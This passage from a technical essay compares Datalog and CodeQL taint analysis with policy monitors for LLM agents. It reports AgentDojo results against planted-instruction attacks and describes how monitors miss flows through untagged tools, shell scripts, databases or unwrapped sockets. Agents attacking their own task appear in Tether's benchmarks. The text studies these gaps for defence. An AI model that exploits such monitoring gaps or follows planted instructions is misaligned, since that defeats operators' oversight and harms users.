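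An operator writing agent policies faces a similar choice. FORGE's email policy follows DependsOn through the whole history, while its drug data policy uses the narrower relation DependsSameAgent. With components, the operator could write the rules for following influence once and pass in the kind of dependency as a parameter.

### Classes as predicates

QL organises rules with classes, which look like Java classes but have a purely logical meaning. A class is a predicate with one argument, and its members are the values for which the predicate holds. The next example defines a class of tool calls and a subclass for emails. It omits the `toString` predicate that every QL class must define or inherit.

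```
class ToolCall extends @event {
  ToolCall() { uses(this, _) }
  string risk() { result = "low" }
}
class EmailCall extends ToolCall {
  EmailCall() { uses(this, "send_email") }
  override string risk() { result = "high" }
}
```

The line that looks like a constructor creates nothing. It states the condition for membership. In plain Datalog, and with some of the compiler's intermediate predicates merged, the two classes become four rules:

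```
ToolCall(c)     :- Event(c), Uses(c, t).
EmailCall(c)    :- ToolCall(c), Uses(c, "send_email").
Risk(c, "low")  :- ToolCall(c), not EmailCall(c).
Risk(c, "high") :- EmailCall(c).
```

The second rule derives EmailCall(c) only where ToolCall(c) already holds, so membership in the subclass implies membership in the parent class. The two Risk rules implement the call to `risk()`, which uses the definition from the most specific class that contains the value. In the running example, v2 and v4 read files and get the risk "low". The email v6 belongs to both classes, but the negation in the third rule gives it only "high".

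Classes in QL may overlap, unlike ordinary classes in Java. Suppose somebody adds OutsideCall, another subclass of ToolCall, which returns the risk "medium" for calls that reach outside the company. The email now belongs to both EmailCall and OutsideCall, and neither is more specific. QL uses both definitions, so `risk()` returns "high" and "medium" for v6. Avgustinov and colleagues admit that this can confuse beginners, but they could not easily forbid it, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two classes overlap. Overlap is also useful in flow analysis, where several kinds of flow may apply to the same variable.

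For agent policies, overriding is the more dangerous feature. If a general class marks all external sends as forbidden, a new subclass for backup emails can override that and exempt every email it contains, even though the general rule hasn't changed. Plain Deny rules accumulate, so a later rule cannot cancel an earlier one. An operator could therefore use classes to name kinds of action and put the verdicts in plain Deny rules.

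Abstract classes work well for naming kinds of action because an abstract class contains whatever its subclasses contain. Avgustinov and colleagues give the example of a JavaScript check for comparisons that can never succeed because the two sides have different types. Their first version covers only the `===` operator. A `switch` statement also compares values, so they define an abstract class `EqualityTest` with one subclass for each construct and write the check for the abstract class. If somebody later adds a subclass for a third kind of comparison, the check covers it without being edited.

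Classes also protect queries from changes to the database schema. In one version of Semmle's example schema, the table of expressions has a column for the enclosing expression. Moving this information to a separate table would break every query that reads the column directly. Queries that call `getParent()` would still work once the library's developers had rewritten that predicate and its counterpart, `getChildExpr()`.

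Semmle reimplemented Error Prone, a tool that checks Java code for 101 common mistakes, in QL to measure what the language and library save. An experienced QL programmer needed about a month. The QL version has just under 2,000 lines, compared with about 9,400 for the original, excluding its code for suggested fixes. Without Java's package declarations and imports, the original is still 3.5 times as long. Avgustinov and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the code that Java needs to search a syntax tree. Neither count includes the supporting libraries, and the people who made the comparison also designed QL.

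### A shared library for data flow

Most security queries ask whether data can get from one kind of place to another. CodeQL has a library that answers this question for any choice of places. The author describes the sources, the sinks and the barriers, which is CodeQL's name for sanitizers. A query for secrets that leave the program has this skeleton:

```
module SecretConfig implements DataFlow::ConfigSig {
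  predicate isSource(DataFlow::Node n)  { n.asExpr() = callTo("readInternalFile") }
  predicate isSink(DataFlow::Node n)    { n.asExpr() = argumentOf("send") }
  predicate isBarrier(DataFlow::Node n) { n.asExpr() = callTo("redact") }
}
module SecretFlow = TaintTracking::Global<SecretConfig>;

from DataFlow::Node source, DataFlow::Node sink
where SecretFlow::flow(source, sink)
select sink, "Secret data reaches this call."
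```

Here `callTo` and `argumentOf` stand for short helper predicates. The `Global` module takes the three definitions as its parameter and computes the flows. The library supplies the rules for assignments, object fields, arguments and return values, and ensures that data entering a function from one caller returns to the same caller. It can also reconstruct the steps of each flow, so a reviewer can follow it from source to sink.

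The module has two versions. `DataFlow::Global` follows a value only while it stays the same. `TaintTracking::Global` also follows it into new values made from it, such as a longer string that contains the secret. Analysing the four-line program from the introduction requires `TaintTracking::Global` because `combine` makes a new text from the two documents. The policy for that program concerns two labels on one email, so its query would need a second configuration for untrusted data and would report only sinks that both kinds of data reach.

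The same library serves several programming languages. Each language supplies its own basic steps, such as the flow from the right side of an assignment to the left, and the shared code combines them into paths. An improvement to the shared code reaches every query that uses it.

An agent policy gains less from such a library, because two short rules are enough to track one label through an event graph. The benefit would be consistency. If policy authors write these rules separately, one may stop a label at a redaction step and another may forget to. With a shared pair of rules, both policies would treat redaction the same way.

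### Library descriptions in tables

CodeQL's developers originally wrote many of their library descriptions as QL classes. Today an author can write them as rows in an extension file, a plain text file in the YAML format. The following file states that the first argument of `Statement.execute` in Java's database library is a sink for SQL injection, an attack in which hostile input changes a database command:

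```
extensions:
  - addsTo:
      pack: codeql/java-all
      extensible: sinkModel
    data:
      - ["java.sql", "Statement", True, "execute", "(String)", "",
         "Argument[0]", "sql-injection", "manual"]
```

The row identifies the method by package, class, name and parameter types, and `True` extends the description to subclasses. `Argument[0]` is the first argument, where the data does harm. The last column records who or what wrote the row, in this case a person rather than a program that generates descriptions.

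Other tables hold sources, sanitizers and flow summaries, which describe what happens to data inside a method. For `String.concat`, one summary row passes taint from the original string to the result, and a second passes it from the argument to the result. In Datalog terms, an extension file adds input facts to a relation that the library's rules already use. Someone who knows a company's internal framework can therefore describe it without knowing QL, and every existing query for SQL injection will use the new sinks.

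AgentArmor, by Wang and colleagues, already keeps tool descriptions this way, in a tool registry separate from the security checks. Each entry lists a tool's parameters and return values, as well as inputs and outputs that don't appear in the trace, such as a file the tool reads or creates. It gives each of these a data type and an expected level of confidentiality and integrity, and includes a small graph of how data flows between them. A second registry describes individual files, folders and addresses, and a scanner fills in some of these descriptions during the run.

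Many agents receive their tool descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to language models. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) criticises MCP's security annotations as minimal and optional, and notes that the protocol advises clients to treat tools as untrusted. The paper proposes three required labels for every tool: what it can do (read, write or execute), whether its data is sensitive, and whether its output is verified. A company can probably trust these labels for tools it built. On an open market, someone could label a malicious tool as harmless, so the paper calls for additional ways to establish trust.

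This problem is less severe in program analysis, where the people who describe a library usually have no interest in hiding its sinks. An agent's operator would have to write or review the rows for each outside tool. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents that control some of their own tools, leaves such decisions to the host system. The host controls the register of places data may go, and the model cannot use a tool argument to mark an address as trusted. Each operation is also explicitly defined as bringing data in, sending it out, both or neither.

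### Packs, versions and schema upgrades

CodeQL distributes its rules in packs. A query pack contains queries that are ready to run, a library pack contains code for other packs to use, and a model pack contains extension files. Each pack has a name, a three-part version number and a list of the packs it depends on. By convention, the last part of the version number changes for a bug fix, the middle part for a compatible addition and the first part for a change that may break other packs.

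A CodeQL pack can accept a range of versions of another pack. This is convenient, but a new version of a library can change the results of an old query. CodeQL therefore records the exact version of every dependency in a lock file, so two people who use the same lock file run the same rules. A published query pack also includes its dependencies and precompiled queries.

The database also has a version, since its tables may change when developers improve the extractor. CodeQL stores each database with its schema. When developers change the schema, they add an upgrade script that converts the old tables to the new ones and specifies how much of the old data remains usable. The script can rename a table or fill a new column with a default value, but it cannot supply information the old extractor never recorded. Some queries may therefore find less in an upgraded database than in a new one.

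The *Quick Start* for SASY, the project that publishes FORGE's code, describes a much simpler arrangement for agents, in which the developer uploads a single Datalog file that the policy engine can load while it is running. One file is easy to manage for one agent. But if ten teams copy the taint rules into ten files, a correction has to be made in all ten, and the files may end up using different names. Names differ even between two descriptions of the same project. Palumbo and colleagues block an action by deriving Deny, while SASY's *How Enforcement Works* refers to rules for Unauthorized. A Deny rule copied into a system that checks only for Unauthorized would have no effect.

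Version numbers would also help to explain past decisions. To find out why a monitor allowed an email last month, an operator needs the rules, the tool descriptions and the trace as they were then. The register in *Agent libOS* has a generation number that increases with every change. A monitor could log such a number with each verdict, along with the versions of its rule packs. If the trace format changes later, an upgrade script can convert the stored traces. For example, if each dependency edge gained a column for the kind of influence, the script would have to enter "unknown" for old edges, and rules about that column should treat the value cautiously.

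### The email policy rebuilt

The five rules of the running example could be reorganised along these lines. The following design is a proposal, assembled from parts that exist separately in Soufflé, CodeQL, FORGE and AgentArmor. It begins with a component for following influence:

```
.comp Flow {
  .decl Source(e: symbol)
  .decl Barrier(e: symbol)
  .decl Reached(e: symbol)
  Reached(e) :- Source(e).
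  Reached(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Reached(f), not Barrier(e).
}
.init taint  = Flow
.init secret = Flow
```

The two copies replace the four rules for Tainted and HasSecret. Each tool has one row in a table, which gives its name, the direction of the data and the argument that holds the address or path:

```
Tool("read_file",  "in",  "path").
Tool("send_email", "out", "to").
```

A small shared vocabulary connects the table to the events of a run:

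```
ExternalSend(a)  :- Uses(a, t), Tool(t, "out", field),
                    Argument(a, field, place), not Internal(place).
taint.Source(e)  :- ResultOf(e, c), Uses(c, t), Tool(t, "in", field),
                    Argument(c, field, place), Untrusted(place).
secret.Source(e) :- ResultOf(e, c), Uses(c, t), Tool(t, "in", field),
                    Argument(c, field, place), Sensitive(place).
```

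Internal, Untrusted and Sensitive are the operator's lists of places. The policy itself now consists of a single rule:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), taint.Reached(a), secret.Reached(a).
```

For v6, the table shows that `send_email` sends data out and that its `to` argument holds the recipient. The recipient isn't on the internal list, so the vocabulary derives ExternalSend(v6), which the monitor previously had to supply as a fact. Event v3 is the result of reading a file from an untrusted place, and v5 the result of reading one from a sensitive place. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, and the policy denies the email.

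The rebuilt version is longer than the original five rules. It pays off when several rules apply to several tools. With five rules about external sends and four tools that can send, naming every tool in every rule takes 20 rules. The table needs four rows, one definition of ExternalSend and the five policy rules. Changes to the tools also become smaller:

| Change | Tools named in the rules | Tools described in a table |
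|---|---|---|
| The agent gets `post_message`, which can also send data out | Add a version of each rule about external sends | Add one row |
| `send_email` becomes `mail_send` | Edit every rule that names it | Add a row for the new name and keep the old one for stored traces |
| The argument `to` becomes `recipient` | Edit every rule that reads it | Change one row |
| The policy moves to another agent system | List the new tools and edit the rules | List the new tools in the table |

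The rows are input facts, like the earlier list of permitted tools, so the operator can change them without recompiling the policy.

The definition of ExternalSend has a gap. If a call to `send_email` has no `to` argument, perhaps because the tool falls back on a default recipient, there is no place to check and the rule derives nothing. Palumbo and colleagues guard against the same gap in their policy for the AgentDojo benchmark. An additional rule denies a tainted send if the tool has a field for the destination and the call leaves it empty. A tool with no row at all would also escape the policy, so the shared vocabulary should include a default:

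```
Described(t) :- Tool(t, d, field).
Deny(a)      :- Uses(a, t), not Described(t).
```

Semmle's JavaScript library has a similarly cautious default, treating every expression as one that may have side effects unless the class for that kind of expression specifies otherwise.

FORGE's published policies already use parts of this design, though not consistently. The information-flow policies name `read_file` and `send_email` directly. In the published excerpt of the airline policy, each of the seven denial rules names one tool. The airline requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a reservation, but the printed rule covers only `book_reservation`, so the other tools need rules of their own. The retail policy expresses the same requirement for all its tools at once:

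```
Deny(a) :- Actions(a), IsWriteTool(a),
           not UserConfirmed(), not PreservedConfirmation(a).
```

A new tool that changes orders only has to be added to IsWriteTool. The AgentDojo policy is the most like a table. The operator assigns each tool with consequences to an effect class, such as deletion, cancellation or a change of credentials. One rule then denies any action whose effect the user did not ask for, whichever tool carries it out.

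Palumbo and colleagues wrote their `git push` policy for Copilot, a coding agent. They say that moving it to another coding agent means listing that agent's tools for editing and pushing, while the logic of the scans stays the same. With a table, someone would still have to find out what each new tool does, but they could record it in rows without editing a rule. SASY's *Enforce Policy on Claude Code* describes a Datalog policy for another coding agent. Among other things, the policy stops pushes to a public repository from a tainted session.

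Coding agents also show where one row per tool is not enough. Copilot pushes code through `run_in_terminal`, a general shell tool, so the table would need a separate row for each command pattern:

```
CommandEffect("run_in_terminal", "git push", "push").
CommandEffect("run_in_terminal", "curl",     "send").
```

Such rows are easy to add, but a script called `deploy.sh` might push code without the command matching either pattern. The operator would have to combine the table with a sandbox like Tether's, or replace the shell with narrower tools that each have one describable effect.

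## Why rules raise false alarms and miss real flows

A logically correct rule can still give the wrong result, for three main reasons. The analysis may merge data from separate uses of the same code and report a flow that no run of the program can produce. A library description may be wrong or missing, so a label spreads too far or stops too early. Or the engine may never have received the facts that the rule needs. Merging mostly causes false alarms, while bad descriptions and missing facts can also hide real flows.

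### Two callers and one function

A function with two callers is enough to cause a false alarm. The Java-like program below passes a public price list and a secret salary list through the same method, then sends only the prices:

```
class Formatter {
  String tidy(String t) { return t; }
}
a = new Formatter();
b = new Formatter();
x = a.tidy(prices);      // call 1
y = b.tidy(salaries);    // call 2
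send(x);
```

A real `tidy` would remove surplus spaces, but returning the text unchanged keeps the example short. An analysis without context sensitivity has a single variable `t` for both calls, so it works with four assignments:

```
Assign(t, prices).   Assign(t, salaries).
Assign(x, t).        Assign(y, t).
```

A recursive label rule carries the secret label from `salaries` to `t`, and from `t` to both `x` and `y`. The analysis therefore reports `send(x)` as a leak. The reported path enters `tidy` at call 2 and returns at call 1, which cannot happen in any run.

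Call-site sensitivity keeps a separate copy of the method's variables for each place in the code that calls it. With `t1` for call 1 and `t2` for call 2, the assignments become:

```
Assign(t1, prices).     Assign(x, t1).
Assign(t2, salaries).   Assign(y, t2).
```

The label now reaches only `t2` and `y`, and the false alarm disappears. Object sensitivity instead keeps one copy for each receiver, the object on which the program calls the method. It identifies an object by the line that creates it. Here it keeps one copy of `t` for `a` and another for `b`, so the result is the same.

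The two approaches give different results on other programs. If both calls use `a`, object sensitivity has only one copy of `t`, and the false alarm returns. Call-site sensitivity fails if the program calls `tidy` through another method of the class:

```
String tidyAll(String v) { return this.tidy(v); }
```

If the program calls `a.tidyAll(prices)` and `b.tidyAll(salaries)`, every call to `tidy` comes from the same line inside `tidyAll`, so the two lists share a copy of `t` again.

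| Program | No context | Call site | Receiver object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects, direct calls | false alarm | correct | correct |
| One object, direct calls | false alarm | correct | false alarm |
| Two objects, calls through `tidyAll` | false alarm | false alarm | correct |

An analysis that used both kinds of context would get all three programs right. In *Hybrid Context-Sensitivity for Points-To Analysis*, Kastrinis and Smaragdakis (2013) report that combining them everywhere takes too much computation, but a selective combination works well for Java.

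### What context costs

*Pick Your Contexts Well* (Smaragdakis, Bravenboer and Lhoták, 2011) uses Doop to measure how context affects the analysis of real programs. One measure is the number of casts that the analysis cannot prove safe. A cast tells Java to treat an object as a member of a certain class, and it causes an error at run time if the object doesn't belong to that class. Extra context only rules out flows that cannot happen, so any cast it removes from the count was a false alarm.

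The table shows the results for `chart`, one of the DaCapo benchmark programs, on a single thread. From the third row on, the analysis also uses context to tell apart objects that the same line creates.

| Context for each method | Objects per variable, average | Casts that may fail | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 1,457 | 72 s |
| Receiver | 36.0 | 1,275 | 380 s |
| Receiver, with context for objects | 20.1 | 1,023 | 1,199 s |
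| Receiver and calling object | 9.4 | 859 | 2,496 s |
| Receiver and the object that created it | 6.7 | 739 | 688 s |
| Receiver and a class | 6.8 | 785 | 199 s |
| Two classes | 8.5 | 984 | 143 s |

The most precise analysis removes about half of the suspicious casts but takes nearly ten times as long as the analysis without context. It is still much faster than the analysis that uses the calling object, although both keep two pieces of context. Objects often call their own methods, and then the calling object is the receiver, so the second piece of context adds nothing. The most precise analysis instead uses the object that created the receiver, which is more likely to distinguish one use of a method from another.

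The last two rows replace some or all of the objects with classes, of which a program has far fewer. Smaragdakis and colleagues use the class whose code creates the object, because the method under analysis already indicates most of what the receiver's own class would add. On the program `xalan`, with one object and one class as context, the analysis took 831 seconds with the creating class and 4,399 with the receiver's own class. Using the creating class also left 123 fewer casts on the list.

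### Why an analysis stops scaling

Adding context can make an analysis more precise without adding facts. Take a method with 100 variables, each of which seems to refer to 50 objects. Without context, that makes 100 · 50 = 5,000 facts. If the analysis distinguishes 50 contexts and each variable refers to one object in each, there are still 100 · 50 · 1 = 5,000 facts, but they are more precise. If the contexts separate nothing, each variable refers to all 50 objects in every context, which makes 250,000 facts. A second level of context that also separates nothing multiplies this by 50 again, to 12.5 million.

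Imprecision also creates more contexts. If a variable seems to refer to 50 receivers, a call on it gives the called method up to 50 contexts, even if the program only uses one of those receivers there. Those contexts produce more surplus facts, which can create still more contexts. On `chart`, the analysis that included the calling object in its contexts derived 107 million context-sensitive points-to facts, while the more precise analysis, which included the receiver's creator instead, derived 23 million.

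Some imprecision is unavoidable when analyzing Java because of arrays, exceptions, static fields (which all objects of a class share) and reflection, which lets a program choose a class or method by name while it runs. Smaragdakis and colleagues describe its effect as a scalability wall. An analysis either finishes fairly quickly or, for practical purposes, never does, and program size is a poor guide to which will happen. Their most precise analysis finished easily on six of the ten DaCapo programs but did not finish on the other four. The version with two classes finished on all ten.

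*Introspective Analysis* describes the same pattern in later results. A two-level object-sensitive analysis failed to finish two of ten programs within 90 minutes and took more than 1,000 seconds on another two, but it took under 200 seconds on most programs of similar or larger size. Context-insensitive analyses scaled well on all of these programs. A user who wants deep context therefore needs a faster analysis to fall back on.

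### One history for every action

An agent trace keeps tool calls separate, so two calls to `read_file` never share variables. But FORGE links every model message to its whole history, which merges data flows at the language model. One untrusted document therefore taints every later message and tool call in the conversation.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise the vendor document and email the summary to `anna@example.com`. The address comes from the user, but the email depends on the document, so a policy that forbids sending tainted data externally blocks the email. If the user then asks for a meeting with a customer, the same history taints the invitation, even if the document did not influence it.

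Call-site or object sensitivity wouldn't help, because the graph merges the inputs of a single model call, and nobody can split that call into smaller steps. But the monitor can inspect the arguments the call produces and check whether the address appears in the user's request, whatever else the model has read.

Palumbo and colleagues compared these two approaches on AgentDojo, whose tasks cover banking, Slack, travel and office work, using an agent that ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The whole-history approach used the policy of FIDES, an earlier information-flow defence. It forbids any consequential tool call once the history contains untrusted content, and any disclosure of confidential data to a destination not cleared to receive it. The other approach used rules on where each argument of a tool call came from. They also tested having a language model choose which tools to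 permit for each request.

Each configuration ran five times on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 949 attacks. In every run in the table, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence against planted instructions.

| Defence besides repeating the request | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
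| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Rules on where each argument came from | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The FIDES policy and the argument rules were about equally secure, since the difference between their attack success rates, 0.6 and 0.9 per cent, is within the variation between runs. If an attack counts only when the monitor failed to block its tool calls, the rates fall to 0.3 and 0.2 per cent. The other successful attacks were all in the text of the agent's final answer. But the argument rules let the agent complete almost twice as many ordinary tasks as the FIDES policy did.

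### The rule that made the difference

The main difference is how the two policies treat a tainted action. The argument policy allows such an action if its destination comes from somewhere the policy trusts:

```
Deny(a) :- IsSink(a), Tainted(a), DestValue(a, v), not Anchored(v).
```

A value is anchored if it appears in the user's request, the operator's records or another trusted source. Anna's address is in the request, so this rule allows the summary to be sent. If the planted instruction supplies a different address, that address is not anchored and the rule blocks the email. The rule doesn't check the email's text, so the document can still influence what Anna reads.

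Deletions and similar actions need a stricter check, because the user may describe a target without naming it. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the file's name appears only in a tool result. The policy therefore finds the largest file in the listing and checks that the agent chose it.

This check initially had a loophole. Suppose the largest file is `backup.zip` and the next largest is `accounts.db`. After the agent deletes the backup and rereads the listing, `accounts.db` is the largest file, so an attacker could have it deleted too. An added rule denies the action if any listing in the history points to a different target. The first listing points to `backup.zip`, so the rule denies the second deletion.

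The policy can check only the selection criteria its authors wrote rules for. In a few of the runs without the repeated request, an agent booked a hotel the attacker had asked for. The user had set a price limit and asked for the best rating, but the rules checked neither.

Palumbo and colleagues attribute the gain to checking individual arguments instead of the whole history. They didn't remove the rules one at a time, so the results don't show how much the destination rule contributes on its own. The comparison also tests only FIDES's policy, not the full system, which can hide tool results from the model and may therefore keep some taint out of the history. A newer model than GPT-4o might also resist more attacks without a policy, so either policy would help less.

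Even the argument rules lowered ordinary task completion by about 21 percentage points. Under these rules, the monitor refused at least one action in 151 of the 485 runs without an attack, compared with 287 under the FIDES policy. Most of these refusals were probably false denials, although an agent can also attempt something wrong without an attacker's help. Agents still completed the task in 36 of the 151 runs, but in only 10 of the 287.

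Some tasks are hard for any rule of this kind. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay an attached invoice, the account number comes from the invoice. The rule cannot distinguish a genuine number from one an attacker inserted unless the operator already has the payee on record.

### Missing and wrong descriptions

Library descriptions cause a different kind of error. If a library call has no flow summary, the analysis carries no taint through it, as Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, explain. Take a short program with three library calls:

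```
doc  = readVendorFile();
text = decode(doc);
send(text);
```

To find the flow, the analysis needs descriptions that mark `readVendorFile` as a source, `decode` as a function that passes taint from its argument to its result, and `send` as a sink. If any of these is missing, the analysis reports nothing. If the description of a sanitizer is missing, the analysis raises a false alarm, because the label continues past a step that has already made the data safe.

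| Description | Effect if it is missing | Effect if it is there but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source | missed flow | false alarm |
| Flow summary | missed flow | false alarm |
| Sink | missed flow | false alarm |
| Sanitizer | false alarm | missed flow |

The more descriptions a flow needs, the more likely the analysis is to miss it. Suppose each necessary description has a 90 per cent chance of existing, independently of the others. The analysis then has a 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, chance of finding a flow that needs three descriptions. A path that runs through five library functions between source and sink needs seven, which lowers the chance to about 48 per cent.

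A summary can also be incomplete. Cao and colleagues studied CodeQL's taint tracking for JavaScript and found that most of the gaps that caused it to miss flows were in library functions CodeQL already described. A count of described functions therefore overstates how much of a library the analysis covers.

Writing these descriptions takes a lot of manual work. Dutta, Lahiri and Garbervetsky (2021), in *InspectJS*, call it "more of an art than a science". They combined manual descriptions with machine learning to find likely sinks in JavaScript libraries. CodeQL also infers some sources from names. According to *Beware of the Unexpected* (2023), its query for sensitive data in log files looks for variables whose names suggest secrets. Such a query can report a harmless variable called `passwordLength` and miss a password stored in `s`.

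### Descriptions from a language model

Language models have seen many libraries in use, so they can suggest descriptions for functions that nobody has described yet. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, combined GPT-4 with CodeQL in this way. Their system, also called IRIS, works in four steps:

1. CodeQL collects the outside library functions that a Java project calls, and the parameters of the project's own public functions.
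2. The language model labels them as sources or sinks for one type of vulnerability.
3. IRIS turns the labels into rows for CodeQL's description tables, and CodeQL searches for flows.
4. The language model reads the code around each reported path and filters out likely false alarms.

The language model's labels let CodeQL find a flaw in the Java library `cron-utils`. A function checks text from the user and, if the text is invalid, copies it into an error message. Another library then interprets the message as code, which lets an attacker run commands. CodeQL had hand-written descriptions for more than 360 Java library modules, but not the ones it needed for this path. It found the flow after the language model labelled the function's input as a source and the call that interprets the message as a sink.

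Li and colleagues tested IRIS on 120 known vulnerabilities, one in each of 120 Java projects. CodeQL alone found 27 and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55, so both missed more than half. On average, nearly 85 per cent of IRIS's reports were false, compared with about 90 per cent of CodeQL's. IRIS didn't infer sanitizers, so it relied on its final filter to remove reports about data that was already safe.

Later systems have the language model write more. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) presents MoCQ, which generates whole queries. Its evaluation on 132 Java vulnerabilities compared CodeQL's own queries with MoCQ's, running each with CodeQL's built-in source and sink labels and with IRIS's. MoCQ's queries did better with either set of labels, and IRIS's labels helped further, so better labels are still needed even when the queries improve.

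*QLCoder* (2025) presents an agent that starts from a known vulnerability and fills in a CodeQL query template. According to *Less Is More* (2026), all of QLCoder's queries compiled and 53.4 per cent succeeded on IRIS's benchmark. That figure is not directly comparable with IRIS's 46 per cent, because QLCoder is told which vulnerability to write a query for and because, according to the *IRIS* repository, the benchmark grew by 93 vulnerabilities in August 2025. *Less Is More* notes that none of these systems tests different levels of language-model involvement under controlled conditions, so it is still unclear whether a model should write only labels or entire queries.

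*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes LLMVD.js, which does not use a dedicated analysis engine. Instead, language-model agents read the code, propose vulnerabilities and test them by running exploits. LLMVD.js confirmed 84 per cent of the vulnerabilities in public benchmarks, while earlier program analysis tools confirmed less than 22 per cent. It also produced working exploits for 36 of 260 recently released packages, while the traditional tools produced at most two.

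These results are for JavaScript, so they don't compare directly with IRIS's, but they suggest that a language model can find many flaws without a complete set of library descriptions. A working exploit is good evidence that an alarm is real, but failing to find one proves little. A Datalog analysis, by contrast, checks every flow that its facts and descriptions contain.

An agent's operator could have a language model draft tool descriptions in the same way. If a monitor blocked every reported flow, about 85 of every 100 blocks would be wrong at IRIS's rate of false reports. But an agent with 20 tools needs only a few dozen rows, so a person can check each one before the monitor uses it, which would be impractical for the far larger number of functions in Java's libraries.

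### A tool without a fixed description

A shell tool has no single correct description, because the text of a command doesn't show what a script it runs will do. If the operator describes the shell as a tool that can send data anywhere, a taint policy blocks nearly every command after the agent reads an untrusted page. If the description covers only what the command text mentions, the policy misses an upload made by a script.

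*Tether* avoids this choice by deriving the description from what the command does in its sandbox. It cautiously assumes that a script passes data from the files it reads to the files it then writes. This is another form of merging, but within a single process.

The developers tested Tether on two benchmarks that mix ordinary software tasks with attacks by the agent. They used the same policy for every task, changing only the initial labels for sensitive files. Tether blocked every attack in scope and raised false alarms on 2.3 per cent of the ordinary runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0 per cent in LinuxArena. Merging within a single command seems to do less damage than merging an agent's whole history, but the benchmarks and policies differ too much from AgentDojo's to compare the results directly.

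The results exclude two groups of runs. In one, the agent used services outside the trace, such as a database or a background process. If one command writes a secret to a database and a later command reads it back, Tether cannot follow the secret through the database server. It can detect and block contact with the server, but that would also stop ordinary database work. In the other group, the attack does harm only through the meaning of what the agent writes, with no forbidden flow between files or addresses.

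### Facts that nobody recorded

Even with precise rules and complete descriptions, an engine can only analyze the facts it receives. If CodeQL's extractor cannot process a file, perhaps because the project doesn't build, the database lacks that file's code. A query then finds no flow through the file, and the empty result looks the same as one for a safe file unless somebody checks the extraction log. IRIS's benchmark includes only projects that compile, so its detection rates don't show how often such failures hide a vulnerability.

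Doop's developers had to leave out facts deliberately. Doop normally works out which classes and methods a reflective call may use by looking for fixed names in the code. Where it finds none, it has to assume the call could use almost any class or method. In the program `jython`, 244 places in the code could in theory have created over 1.1 million objects in total. With reflection analysis on, even the simplest object-sensitive analysis could not handle `jython`, and an analysis without any context could not handle `hsqldb`.

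Smaragdakis and colleagues therefore switched reflection analysis off for these two programs. The benchmark starts the main part of `hsqldb` through reflection, so they also had to specify its entry point for Doop by hand. Without the many possible flows that reflection analysis adds, the analyses could finish, but they no longer covered flows that depend on the remaining reflective calls.

In an agent system, the gap may be an action that bypasses the monitor's wrappers, such as a direct write to a network socket. The monitor receives no candidate action, so no rule runs. Palumbo and colleagues explain that a developer has to close such a gap in FORGE by wrapping the library or function that the new channel uses.

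The effect of a missing fact depends on how the policy uses it. In the running example, the outcomes would be:

| Missing record | Result |
|---|---|
| The vendor document came from an untrusted source | The rules derive no taint, and the email goes out |
| The email depends on the sensitive file | The rules derive no secret label for the email, and it goes out |
| The agent requested the email | The monitor never evaluates the policy, and the email goes out |

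A missing approval fact can make the monitor block an acceptable action. If a manager approves a protected call by telephone, the monitor has no record of the approval, and the rule that denies the call with `not HasApproval(a)` blocks it. Such a false denial usually comes to light quickly because somebody complains, but nobody complains when a missing taint fact lets a forbidden action through.

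An operator can look for these silent gaps by comparing two independent records. For a codebase, these are the lists of files in the build and in the CodeQL database. For an agent, they are the firewall's log of outgoing connections and the record of actions the monitor approved. A connection with no matching action has bypassed the wrappers, and its destination can help the operator find the code responsible.

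## Deciding which alarms people see and which actions are blocked

Even good CodeQL queries raise some false alarms, so GitHub also controls which results developers see. It labels each query by how reliable and how serious its results are, and groups queries into suites by those labels. When developers propose a change, they see only the alarms it introduces, and they can dismiss an alarm by recording a reason. An agent's operator can use similar controls for rules that only report violations, but a rule that blocks actions needs a much lower error rate.

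### Labels and suites

A query's precision label indicates roughly what share of its results are true positives. GitHub's *Query metadata style guide* lists four levels, from low to very high, and GitHub staff assign one after testing the query. They also consider how relevant the results are in context, so the label is partly a matter of judgement.

Each query also has a separate severity label of error, warning or recommendation, and security queries also have a score from 0 to 10. GitHub's *CodeQL code scanning* (2021) explains that GitHub collects published vulnerabilities of the types a query looks for and takes the 75th percentile of their scores on CVSS, a standard severity scale. If five such vulnerabilities scored 4.0, 5.5, 6.5, 8.1 and 9.8, the query would get 8.1, which counts as high, whereas their average of 6.8 would count as medium. Because the score depends on the type of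 weakness and not on where it appears, an alarm in a test script gets the same score as one from the same query in a login page.

GitHub revises these labels. For example, it lowered a C# query about format strings from critical (9.3) to high (7.3) because this weakness is less severe in memory-safe languages.

A CodeQL suite is a file that selects queries, usually by their labels. Tweag (2025), a software consultancy, quotes part of the file for an experimental CodeQL suite, which includes security queries with high or very high precision. According to GitHub's *CodeQL query suites*, the default suite contains highly precise queries that return few false alarms, and the `security-extended` suite adds queries with slightly lower precision and severity. GitHub states in *You can now use the security extended query suite in code scanning* (2023) that the default suite is meant to find the security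 issues most relevant to developers while minimising false alarms. A third suite, `security-and-quality`, adds checks on structure and maintainability.

GitHub raised several C and C++ queries to high precision, so they now run in the default suite. One of them looks for functions that a program uses without declaring them. GitHub turned off its results for databases created without building the code, presumably because those results were too unreliable. The same rule can therefore need different precision labels depending on the facts it receives. For example, a rule about uploads may be precise when the agent uploads through a dedicated tool but imprecise when it uses a shell.

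### New alarms and dismissed alarms

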